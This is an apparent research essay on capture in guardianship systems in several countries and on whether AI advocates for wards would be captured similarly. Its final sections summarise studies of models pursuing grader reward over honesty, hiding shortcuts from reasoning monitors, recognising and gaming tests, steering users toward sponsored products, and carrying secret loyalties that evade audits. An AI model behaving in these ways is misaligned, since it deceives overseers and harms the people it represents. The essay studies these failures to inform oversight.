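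About 13% of investigations led to court action. Another 82% needed no further action because the investigation had either solved the problem or found no evidence of one. OPG filed 431 court applications during the year, mostly to remove deputies or attorneys (agents people choose for themselves). It doesn't seem to publish how many removals the court ordered. Even if all 431 applications had been about deputies, they would have affected only 0.7% of deputyships.

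The main advantage of this design is that the supervisor can bring a case. When a court examiner in New York warned a judge about Yvonne Murphy, the warning sat in the file for years. The Office of the Public Guardian can itself apply to the Court of Protection, and a judge then has to rule. This restores the opposing side, which most guardianship cases lose once the court has appointed a guardian.

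### Attorneys get much less scrutiny

OPG registers lasting powers of attorney, the documents that appoint attorneys, but attorneys don't normally file yearly reports or take out a bond. The register held 10.6 million powers of attorney in March 2026, about 165 for each deputyship. Many of the people who signed them can still manage their own affairs, so the number in use is much smaller.

OPG therefore depends mostly on other people to notice abuse by attorneys. In one case, a council reported that attorneys were neglecting a person and giving away that person's money. The attorneys wouldn't provide accounts, so OPG got the records from financial institutions. By the time the court cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy, the person was in debt and had suffered serious injuries.

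The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* lists 2,849 investigations in 2022–23. By 2025–26 the number had risen to 3,645. This doesn't show that abuse is increasing, because people may be reporting a larger share of cases. For example, if the true number of abuse cases fell from 200 to 150 while the share reported rose from 20% to 40%, reported cases would rise from 40 to 60.

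The figures also depend on what OPG chooses to investigate. In 2025–26 the number of concerns it received rose by 17%, but the number it accepted fell by 5%, partly because staff screened them more strictly. When attorneys don't pay a care home's fees, for example, OPG now contacts them first instead of opening a full investigation. That seems sensible, since families are sometimes just slow to decide whether to sell a house. It is also much milder than petitioning for guardianship, as some American nursing homes do when a bill goes unpaid.

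### Thefts by guardians in Japan

Japan's family courts appoint and supervise guardians. The country's Supreme Court publishes how much guardians take through misconduct each year, which no American state seems to do. The totals below come from the health ministry's overview of adult guardianship, *成年後見制度の現状* (2026). The figures for professionals, such as lawyers, come from the Supreme Court Family Bureau's table of misconduct cases, *後見人等による不正事例*.

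| Year | Cases | Loss (billion yen) | Cases involving professionals | Loss in those cases (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 831 | 5.67 | 22 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 521 | 2.97 | 37 | 0.11 |
| 2016 | 502 | 2.60 | 30 | 0.09 |
| 2017 | 294 | 1.44 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 250 | 1.13 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 2019 | 201 | 1.12 | 32 | 0.20 |
| 2020 | 185 | 0.79 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 169 | 0.53 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 2022 | 191 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.21 |
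| 2023 | 184 | 0.70 | 29 | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 188 | 0.79 | 27 | 0.15 |
| 2025 | 178 | 0.79 | 26 | 0.16 |

The yearly loss fell by 86%, from a little over $50 million at 2014 exchange rates to about $5 million. The number of people under guardianship grew over the same period, so the fall isn't due to fewer guardianships. But each case appears in the year the court finished dealing with it, which may be well after the theft.

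The courts' main new measure was the guardianship support trust, which began in February 2012. The guardian keeps enough money for daily expenses, and the rest goes to a trust bank, which releases it only on a written instruction from the court. Since 2018 the courts have also counted the use of ordinary bank accounts that work the same way. In the deterrence model, these trusts and accounts reduce the amount a guardian can steal, while auditing raises the chance of catching one who does.

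By the end of 2025, guardians had opened trusts for 31,234 people and opened restricted bank accounts for 13,511, according to the Supreme Court Family Bureau's *後見制度支援信託等の利用状況等について* (2026). They had put about 1.49 trillion yen into them. The need for permission doesn't seem to cause long delays. Courts issued 708 instructions to release money in 2025, 35% of them by the next day and 82.5% within a week. However, the figures don't include refusals, and the protection depends on how well the judge reviews each request, as a court also approved many of April Parks's fees.

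### Whether the trusts caused the fall

*後見センターだより（第37回）* (2023), a newsletter from Osaka's family court, attributes the fall in cases to the trusts and restricted accounts, together with closer supervision through yearly reports. The timing only partly supports this. Cases fell by 310 in 2015, the largest drop in the series, but by the end of 2014 only 3,405 people had ever had a trust, out of roughly 185,000 under guardianship. Most of the thefts that courts dealt with in 2015 had probably happened before that year, so the trusts can't explain much of the drop.

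The trusts better explain why cases then fell. Guardians put the money of 13,566 people into trusts in 2015 and 2016, and cases fell from 502 in 2016 to 294 in 2017. The average loss per case also fell by about a third between 2014 and 2025, as we would expect if guardians could reach less money.

The courts may also have been uncovering thefts from earlier years. Cases rose from 624 in 2012 to 831 in 2014, according to the Supreme Court Family Bureau's *成年後見人等による不正報告件数及び後見制度支援信託等の累計契約者数について*. Of the people who got trusts in 2015 and 2016, 78% already had a guardian, and a guardian who has to hand over the savings must first show that the money is still there. If stricter checks uncovered years of past theft at once, cases would rise and then fall even if guardians went on stealing at the same rate. People who blame weak monitoring also predict this rise and fall, but they expect theft itself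 to decline afterwards.

Another possible cause is that courts appointed fewer relatives. Relatives made up about 35% of new guardians in 2014 and 16.4% in 2025. Cases that didn't involve professionals, most of which presumably involved relatives, fell from 809 to 152. The number of cases involving professionals hardly changed even though professionals now look after many more people, so each professional is probably less likely to steal than before.

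Replacing a relative with a professional guardian adds a fee, which Tokyo's family court has put at a standard 20,000 yen a month before any extras, or 240,000 yen a year. Recorded theft in 2014, the worst year, averaged about 31,000 yen for each person under guardianship. Unless courts were missing most of the theft, an average ward with an honest relative would lose more to a professional's fees than to the risk of theft by that relative. For a ward with large savings and a daughter willing to serve as guardian, a trust is much cheaper than a professional.

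Progress has also stalled. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of people who had ever had a trust or restricted account rose by 45%, but yearly theft cases fell only from 185 to 178, and yearly losses stayed at about 790 million yen. The remaining thefts may come largely from everyday accounts, or from savings that courts consider too small for a trust.

### Paid supervisors and the 2026 reform

A Japanese court can also appoint a supervisor to watch the guardian, for example when the estate is large or when guardian and ward stand to inherit from the same person. Courts appointed 2,108 supervisors in 2025, about one for every 20 new guardians, and the ward usually pays them. The ward can't choose this second advocate either, and it can fail like the others. Kuroda's *成年後見人らによる成年被後見人の預貯金着服と成年後見監督人・家庭裁判所（国）の責任* analyses a lawsuit against both the supervisor and the state over savings that guardians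 had embezzled from a severely disabled person who couldn't communicate and had no close family left.

The court also reviews a guardian's work before setting the guardian's fee. Japanese courts received 208,639 fee requests in 2025, on top of 176,765 supervision cases, or about one and a half filings in total for each of the 259,901 people in the system. A guardian who never requests a fee avoids one of these reviews, though Rebecca Fierle's unclaimed fees in Florida suggest that failing to request one should itself prompt questions.

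On 17 June 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law replacing the present guardianship system, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* (2026). The law must take effect by December 2028. The Justice Ministry Civil Affairs Bureau's *成年後見制度に関する制度改正の状況について* (2026) describes both systems. Today a person with severe dementia gets a guardian with power over all their property, and the arrangement can end only if they recover. Under the new law, courts will appoint an "assistant" with powers over specific matters, such as dividing an inheritance, and can end the arrangement when the person no longer needs it. The assistant must report on the person's condition every year, so the court can regularly consider whether the person still needs one.

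The law also makes it easier to remove someone for neglect. Courts can currently remove a guardian only for misconduct or serious unfitness. They will be able to remove an assistant whenever the person's interests especially require it, for example if the assistant never meets the person. This ground will also apply to existing guardians, who otherwise keep their present powers unless someone asks for a change.

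Before the law passed, Shimizu (2026) doubted in *成年後見制度の改正について* that guardianship would really become something people could leave. There is good reason for this doubt, since 93.4% of petitions in 2025 listed managing or closing bank accounts as a main reason, and someone with dementia who needs help with a bank account this year will usually need it next year too.

A parliamentary committee was more worried about people losing protection. Guardians can currently cancel most contracts that a ward signs, and the committee asked the government to prevent more consumers from being cheated once guardians lose that broad power.

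### When a state agency is the guardian

Australian tribunals can appoint a relative. If nobody suitable is available, they usually appoint a public guardian for personal decisions and a public trustee for financial ones. Queensland's Public Trustee managed the finances of 9,316 people under tribunal orders in 2019–20. It has no shareholders, and its clients can't switch to another provider.

Complaints from clients and their families led the state's Public Advocate, an independent official, to review the agency's fees. The resulting report, *Preserving the financial futures of vulnerable Queenslanders* (2021), found that the main fee depended partly on how often a client was in contact with the agency. In 2019–20, many clients who lived in the community were liable for A$6,404 a year. Those in contact more than once a fortnight were liable for the highest rate, A$8,967, which was almost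 37% of a single person's disability pension. Charging more for frequent contact gives clients a reason not to complain.

Some clients paid several times for the same thing. The agency charged three separate fees on money held in one of its investment funds. It also charged clients for outside financial advice, which always recommended investing according to the agency's own manual.

Rebates capped the fees at 5% of a client's assets, but the assets included the client's home. A woman with a $400,000 house, $20,000 in savings and a pension that just covers her living costs would have a cap of $21,000, so she would get no reduction. Fees of $6,404 a year would reduce her savings to $5,000, the level at which hardship relief became available, in less than two and a half years. In New South Wales, relief started at $75,000.

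The fees were high partly because the agency had to fund itself. In 2019–20 it provided $38.4 million of free and discounted services, including $4.8 million of free wills for the public, and the state didn't reimburse it. Interest income had once covered this cost, but by then it fell about $17 million short. Clients' fees made up most of the difference, so people who couldn't leave were helping to pay for other people's wills. This fits the definition of capture, although nobody stole anything and many of the discounts went to poorer clients.

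The agency also had a conflict of interest when clients tried to leave. In one of the review's case studies, it opposed a client's appeal, arguing that he lacked capacity. It also resisted the appointment of another administrator, who wanted to claim against the agency for lost funds. The agency may have been right about the client's capacity, but it stood to gain from keeping that administrator out.

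A later review by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers found the fees reasonable and largely comparable with those elsewhere, according to the Public Trustee of Queensland's *Public Trustee welcomes independent report into fees and charges*. That is a fair point about the overall level, and up to 82% of clients got some rebate. But fees can be reasonable on average while homeowners on pensions pay far too much.

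Queensland has since fixed some of this. The Queensland Government's *Queensland Public Trustee to Reduce Fees for its Most Vulnerable Customers* (2022) announced a freeze on property fees and charges for incidental expenses. The Public Advocate (Qld)'s *Implementation Update* (2025) adds that the Public Trustee no longer counts the family home when it calculates rebates, and no longer charges for advice to invest only in its own products. A new board monitors the Public Trustee. Since 2022, it has sent an advocacy group 149 clients who wanted to leave, and 28 of them have regained control of their money.

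The Public Advocate also proposed capping fees for pensioners whose main asset is their home, and the government was still considering the proposal in March 2025. The Public Trustee of Queensland still limits hardship relief to people with $5,000 or less in cash assets, according to *GST and our fees*, a page updated for 2026.

### Laws against naming wards

Queensland generally forbids anyone to publish information that identifies a person in a guardianship case, unless a court or tribunal allows it. Other Australian states have similar laws. These laws protect people who don't want their neighbours to read about their dementia, but they also protect guardians from publicity. Britney Spears's conservatorship ended within five months of her speaking about it in public. Under a rule like Queensland's, the press would have needed permission to name her when reporting what she said.

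In Western Australia, critics attacked "gag laws" that stopped people in state care from speaking out, according to Government Career's *Trustee reforms coming*. An audit had found the state's Public Trustee only "partly effective", and the state government promised an independent board and a simpler fee policy.

In 2023, Australia's Disability Royal Commission, a national inquiry into the abuse of disabled people, recommended reversing the rule so that the press could name people unless a tribunal decided otherwise. It also recommended trying supported decision-making first and appointing guardians only as a last resort. In July 2024 the federal government fully accepted 13 of the 172 recommendations that concerned it and accepted 117 in principle. But the states make guardianship law. Queensland called the recommendations "a key priority" in March 2025 but announced no change to its publication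 ban. A simple compromise would be to let wards who can express a wish decide whether to be named.

### Comparing the four systems

| | England and Wales | Japan | Queensland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | A separate agency | The family court, sometimes with a paid supervisor | A tribunal, plus a board that monitors the Public Trustee | Usually the court that appointed the guardian |
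| Whether anyone visits | Yes, at most one in six people with deputies each year | Not routinely | Yes, in some kinds of supported housing | Not after the appointment, in most states |
| Whether losses are insured | Usually, by a security bond | Not generally, but trusts protect large savings | No general bond, but clients can claim against the Public Trustee | Sometimes, by a bond |
| What officials publish | Concerns, investigations and court applications | Cases of theft and money lost | The Public Trustee's fees and finances | Case counts in some states, but no national figure for abuse |

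These systems can't be ranked by how much abuse they have. Japan counts completed cases of misconduct and includes guardians of children. England counts concerns and investigations, and combines deputies with a far larger number of attorneys. A country that looked harder would also find more abuse, so Japan's 178 cases in 2025 might reflect honest guardians, effective financial controls or courts that miss a lot of misconduct.

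Japan's series also leaves out harm like Angelique Friend's court-approved payments to her husband's company or Steven Stryker's do-not-resuscitate order.

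## The case for and against AI advocates

Human visitors see few wards each year. An AI system could in principle check on every ward every day. But most people who propose AI representatives are thinking of ordinary adults, who may lose their influence as AI takes over their work.

### AI delegates for everyone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve citizens partly because they need them to work and pay taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would need citizens less and might come to see them as a nuisance. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked. One of the six remedies the paper lists, described only briefly, is "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" while keeping up with the competition that is pushing humans out.

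In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives the idea more weight. Each person would have an AI that gave advice and acted on their instructions, for example by investing their savings as well as anyone else could. It would warn them if voters were losing control of their government, and point out likely mistakes unless they asked it not to. Greenblatt thinks this would solve most of the problem if it came early enough, though he calls the post "quick guesses" and spent about an hour and a half on it.

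He would also require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. This competition works only if users can recognise a disloyal AI and switch to another.

One commenter asked what a representative could do for workers who have lost their jobs to robots and have nothing left to bargain with. This objection is less serious for wards, who often can't bargain either but usually have legal rights that nobody is enforcing. An advocate who reports an unlawful fee to the court doesn't need bargaining power if the judge acts.

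Others want AI to represent people in politics. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a proxy that would know a voter's preferences and vote on every issue for them. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a less ambitious system that already exists, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, starting from each person's own views.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects that people who delegate politics to an AI don't develop civic virtue or change their minds by meeting opponents. These are real losses for an adult who could have taken part directly, but not for a two-year-old in foster care. The paper also says that open debate between people brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and this objection does apply to wards. If an AI advocate privately settled disputes with the guardian's software, the judge might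 never learn about them.

### A daily visit for every ward

The practical case for AI advocates is strongest for people who have nobody. Suppose an AI system could talk to a ward every morning and read her bank statements and care records for $1 a day, an invented figure. Covering all of the roughly 1.3 million American wards would cost about $475 million a year. Giving each ward half an hour a day with a human visitor would take about 119,000 full-time staff and cost about $7.1 billion a year, even at $30 an hour. The AI would cost $365 a year per ward, which is about two hours of April Parks's time at the rate she charged for opening letters.

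The system could ask a ward whether she had eaten, notice a bill for clothes that never arrived, and send a complaint to the court the same day. With a cheap thermometer, it could have reported the unheated house in Queens. It probably wouldn't see a bruise under a sleeve, so people would still have to visit. It would also need a connection that the guardian couldn't cut off.

In the deterrence model, an AI advocate would deter a guardian as well as an attentive family does if it were equally likely to expose abuse. Like a family's complaints, its reports would deter abuse only if judges acted on them.

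Judges might also receive too many reports to read. If each system sent one mistaken complaint a year, every judge handling guardianships in New York City would get about 1,300. Nobody seems to have published a trial of an AI advocate for wards, so its accuracy is unknown.

### When the other side has a stronger AI

Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal representatives would help only "at the margin". He gives the example of suing a large company. The company can already hire better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent may outsmart them. If both sides use AI, the company can afford far more computing power, and he expects a cheap personal model to lose.

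Equally capable models wouldn't fully solve this, because a company's AIs can all work toward one goal while individuals' AIs pursue different ones. Kulveit concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens".

He says he isn't sure how much the stronger side would gain. His research group tried to study bargaining between AIs, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. The advantage probably depends on the dispute. If a guardian billed for a visit that never happened, a modestly capable AI could show this from the care home's visitor log. A stronger AI would help the guardian more in arguing that a ward needs round-the-clock care at $25,000 a month, because how much care someone needs is a matter of judgment.

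Coordination may also be easier for wards than for the individuals Kulveit has in mind, since all of a guardian's wards would want to know if she was overcharging them. A judge could easily miss Parks's overbilling in one file, but software that compared all her wards' files would be much more likely to detect the pattern. The court would have to let the advocates share their clients' records.

A reply to Kulveit's post accepts that a free market in representatives would favour the rich. It proposes that the government instead assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, which they could adapt to their own values. These AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population.

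If guardian and ward had equal advocates, a wealthy guardian couldn't buy a better one. But the government would control the advocates. A commenter on Greenblatt's post warned that it could require every AI to put obeying the law above all else, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter thought this too simple, because rival groups within a government would resist each other's attempts to control the system.

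A foster child's AI advocate would have an immediate conflict of interest if the state supplied it, because the state would also be the guardian that the AI might need to criticise. An independent body, like the office that hires children's lawyers in Washington State, could supply the AI instead.

### Binding AI by fiduciary duty

Another proposal is to put AI under fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care that lawyers, doctors and trustees owe to the people who depend on them. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries". Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, developed a procedure for building AI systems that meet such duties. The designer first establishes the setting in which the AI will act and whose interests it must serve, then works out what those interests are and how to balance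 them if they conflict. Finally, the designer aligns the system with those interests and checks it against the field's standards of care.

The system can serve people who don't operate it. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical AI that follows its operators' instructions but serves the patients' best interests. Their procedure therefore suits wards better than most proposals do.

Working out someone's interests may be the hardest step. Engineers can try to infer what people want from what they do, but Benthall and Shekman point out that many goals can explain the same behaviour, and that people don't always act in their own interests. The problem is worse for wards. A woman who eats dinner at five every day may do so because her care home serves it then. An AI that learned from her behaviour would partly be learning her guardian's choices.

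*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) applies fiduciary duty to chatbots that act as advisers. These chatbots would have to put a user's well-being ahead of keeping the user talking, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the company behind a chatbot, the chatbot would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans.

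Erickson answers three objections:

- **A chatbot is only a tool, and tools owe nobody loyalty.** Erickson replies that ordinary tools don't advise people on every part of their lives, and that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.
- **The duty is unworkable or would hold back the industry.** Law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint, Erickson argues, but they manage.
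- **A loyal adviser would override users for their own good.** Erickson would have it refuse only egregious requests. It could warn a user about vaping and still answer questions about it.

The second reply is the weakest, because guardians are fiduciaries too. Parks owed her wards loyalty while she was overbilling them. A court can punish a guardian for breaching that duty, but the duty doesn't help the court discover the breach. A patient who distrusts her doctor can get a second opinion or sue, but most wards can't do either without help.

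Some breaches would be hard to notice. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a company that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. An AI advocate with similar instructions could steer wards toward care homes its operator owns, much as Angelique Friend hired her husband's company.

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that even ordinary users can't protect themselves by leaving, because they can't see how a developer trains and changes its system. For Lange, a fiduciary duty arises when a developer's design implies that the AI acts for its users and they reasonably rely on it. A baby or a man with advanced dementia may not rely on an AI in this sense. A court could deal with this by formally appointing the AI's operator, because the duties of a role such as trustee apply as soon as someone takes it on.

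Someone must still be able to enforce the duty. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes fiduciary theory as the most promising basis for giving AI limited authority. But in practice, people would have to be able to oversee the AI and revoke its power, which would be difficult if it were far more capable than they are. Wards already have this difficulty with ordinary human guardians.

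### People who cannot instruct an AI

Most of these proposals assume a user who can instruct the AI, complain about it or switch to another. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) lists AI representatives for policy choices, shareholder votes, work meetings and negotiations, and in each case there is a person who could supply the views.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually test AI representatives against the preferences people express. It also considers AI "trustees", which would act in people's best interests even when those differed from their immediate preferences, as a best-interests advocate does for a child. A baby can't say where she wants to live, so researchers can't run the usual test on an AI that represents her.

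An AI that has to guess what silent people want may make similar guesses for all of them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that groups of language models began discussions with about a third of the diversity of human groups. An AI advocate with this weakness could treat wards alike, as Rebecca Fierle did, but on a far larger scale.

The nearest practical case is in medicine. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, discusses chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions if they lose capacity. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train an AI proxy for such decisions and found 86.7% agreement with it. If this means that 13 of the 15 agreed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. The participants could also tell the proxy when it was wrong, which a patient who has lost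 capacity may be unable to do.

Human surrogates often misjudge patients' wishes too, as *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out, so an AI could still be an improvement. But the paper warns that AI trained on past do-not-resuscitate orders could reproduce racial differences in who has them.

There is less work on children. *A System of Care, Not Control* (2026) asked guardians ad litem to help design ways of keeping foster children safe online, but that is different from having an AI speak for the child in court.

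In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose that AI could speak for future generations, animals and nature. They distinguish the right to speak in a decision from the right to help make it, and an AI could have either, both or neither. Their safeguards are expert involvement, transparency and better understanding of AI among its users. Animals and unborn people can't use any of these safeguards, so they depend on the experts. They also couldn't object if someone with conflicting interests, such as a fishing company in the case of fish, chose those experts.

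The AI itself may also be biased against those it represents. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that language models recognised speciesist statements, which treat animals' interests as less important because of their species, but didn't judge them to be wrong. The models also tended to justify or stay neutral about practices that severely harm farmed animals. Without different training, they would probably be poor advocates for these animals.

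Few writers compare AI with guardianship directly, and those who do address questions other than capture. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers human guardians for AI systems rather than AI guardians for humans. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) uses Britney Spears's conservatorship to suggest how people might feel if a benevolent AI made all of humanity's decisions. Krook argues that even good decisions would not justify the loss of freedom. But Spears's father earned more when she performed more, so her case is a poor model of a guardian with nothing to gain.

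No published work seems to use the record of guardianship abuse to predict how AI advocates could come to serve someone other than the people they represent. Any such prediction is therefore an untested inference from human guardians to AI systems.

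## Which causes of capture carry over to AI advocates

In most of the human cases, the ward couldn't correct the advocate, the court saw little beyond what the advocate reported, and someone other than the ward controlled the advocate's income. An AI advocate could easily work under the same conditions. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how AI systems behave under each condition, though none involved a system representing a ward.

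### Training for the grader

Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader can be a person, another AI or a simple program. A man with advanced dementia couldn't grade his own AI advocate, so someone else would have to judge whether its letters to the court looked like good advocacy.

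Professional guardians face a similar pressure, because they benefit from writing reports that judges like. If judges like whatever is good for wards, a guardian who cares only about pleasing the judge will behave the same way as one who cares about the ward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell these motives apart in AI systems. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while in the other's these preferences were swapped. Both copies then got a coding task that they could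 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On harmless questions of coding style, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often. More training had made the model more likely to do what its grader rewarded, although the developers wanted it to do what they and its users intended.

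These were mostly coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. Newer models may also cheat less. The AI safety firm Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a lot, but an advocate could do every task honestly and still recommend whatever its graders found reasonable, such as a nursing home for everyone who falls.

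Developers also have feedback that courts lack. They can test the AI on fictional wards whose wishes they wrote down in advance, and score it on whether it discovers those wishes and argues for them. They could also ask people who have recovered from delirium or a head injury whether the AI had argued for what they wanted. Ratings from current wards would be less reliable, because a lonely ward may rate a friendly AI highly even if it never looks at her bank statements.

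### Reports that the advocate writes itself

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for misconduct. The weakness of this evidence, as with a guardian's annual report, is that it comes from the party being monitored.

In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the finished work rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

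If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those an overseer could read about would have fallen from 89 to 80, so the model would have seemed to improve slightly while it was getting worse. This was one small run and not part of any product. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

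If a court dismissed every guardian who reported a year without a visit, some guardians would probably visit more, and others would probably stop admitting that they hadn't. Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning for the same reason. A court is less free to do this, because it can hardly ignore a guardian who admits to neglect.

Overseers can get better evidence about an AI than about a guardian. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where it wrote nothing about one. A simpler safeguard is separate software that logs every message the advocate sends and every record it opens. Like statements that come straight from a bank, this log doesn't depend on the advocate's honesty.

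People would still have to review the conversation logs. Daily conversations with 1.3 million wards would produce about 475 million logs a year. If each took ten minutes to review, about 40 full-time staff could read one in every thousand. Each ward would then have about a 31% chance of having at least one conversation read each year. Visitors in England reach a smaller share of people, although a visitor can notice much more than a transcript shows.

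### Who pays for, supplies and can alter the advocate

An AI advocate has no mortgage or gambling debts to pay, and if it can only watch and report, it can't take money from a ward's estate. That should prevent the crudest thefts. But the company that runs the AI can still profit from where the ward lives and what she buys.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could influence its AI in this way. They asked 23 models to recommend flights. The operator's instructions suggested, but didn't require, that the models favour airlines that paid the operator a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. If wards' advocates behaved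 like this, wards with savings would be the most likely to get overpriced services, as the incentives explanation predicts for human guardians.

A hospital that wants a more obliging guardian has to find one, but the operator of an AI advocate can change its recommendations for every ward at once by adding a sentence to its instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations from the open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A ward with dementia is unlikely to ask, but a court could require every AI advocate to compare options and prices before recommending anything. A table may not help when the sponsored product is itself harmful. When the operator instructed the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, they did so in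 all 200 trials with users in financial distress.

These were simulations, and advertising in real products has been more cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes clearly labelled sponsored units as the common pattern in May 2026. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads don't influence answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate system selects the ads. This is a sensible safeguard, and nobody seems to have shown that it has failed. But it is a policy that OpenAI can change, and the ad business is growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers by October 2026, up from 20,000 in late August.

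Ordinary ads probably couldn't pay for an advocate. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than 1 billion weekly users, or at most about $1 a year per user. An advocate at the hypothetical price of $1 a day would cost $365 a year. Referral fees could cover that. If a care home paid one month's charge of $7,500 for each new resident, a single referral would pay for 20 years of advocacy. Erickson proposes requiring AI advisers to disclose such conflicts of interest to the user. For a ward, the disclosure would have to go to the court, which might still approve the arrangement, as a court did in Angelique Friend's case.

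An AI may also favour its own maker. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents chose which company's AI service to use in a program. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the testers told each agent that the rival service was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. The preference may be innocent, since each agent may know its own maker's service best, but Friend could have said the same about her husband's company.

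A supplier could also build a secret loyalty into an AI advocate on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to encourage people with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. They tried five ways of getting the models to reveal this. All five failed unless the auditor knew which politician the model served, and even then none worked in more than 17% of attempts. A monitor that read samples of the training data did find the planted examples. Auditors may learn very little from talking to an AI advocate, so they need to see its training data.

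### Testing an advocate before anyone depends on it

Developers can copy an AI system and test it on as many simulated wards as they like, whereas a court can't watch a guardian handle hundreds of practice cases before appointing her. If a fault appears in 1% of cases, the chance that it appears at least once in 300 independent tests is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

An AI advocate that passes 300 tests without a fault could still have a fault rate of just under 1%, which would affect nearly 13,000 of 1.3 million wards. Finding a fault that appears in 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000 tests at the same 95% confidence level, but software can run them at little expense.

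Testers can also run the same case twice and change one detail, such as whether the advocate's operator owns the care home. If the advocate consistently recommends the home more often when the operator owns it, it is captured. A human guardian can't forget a case on request and decide it again, so being testable in this way may be the greatest advantage of AI advocates over human ones.

All of this assumes that the system treats simulated wards like real ones. An advocate that recognises a test may behave better during it, as a guardian may clean the house before an announced visit. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted. If an advocate recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, a fault that occurs in 1% of real cases would appear in only 0.1% of tests, and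 the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 tests would fall to about 26%. If it recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

Random tests can also miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Lamerton and Roger's models acted on their hidden loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the trigger conditions. If one conversation in 10,000 met those conditions, 300 random tests would have about a 2% chance of exposing the loyalty.

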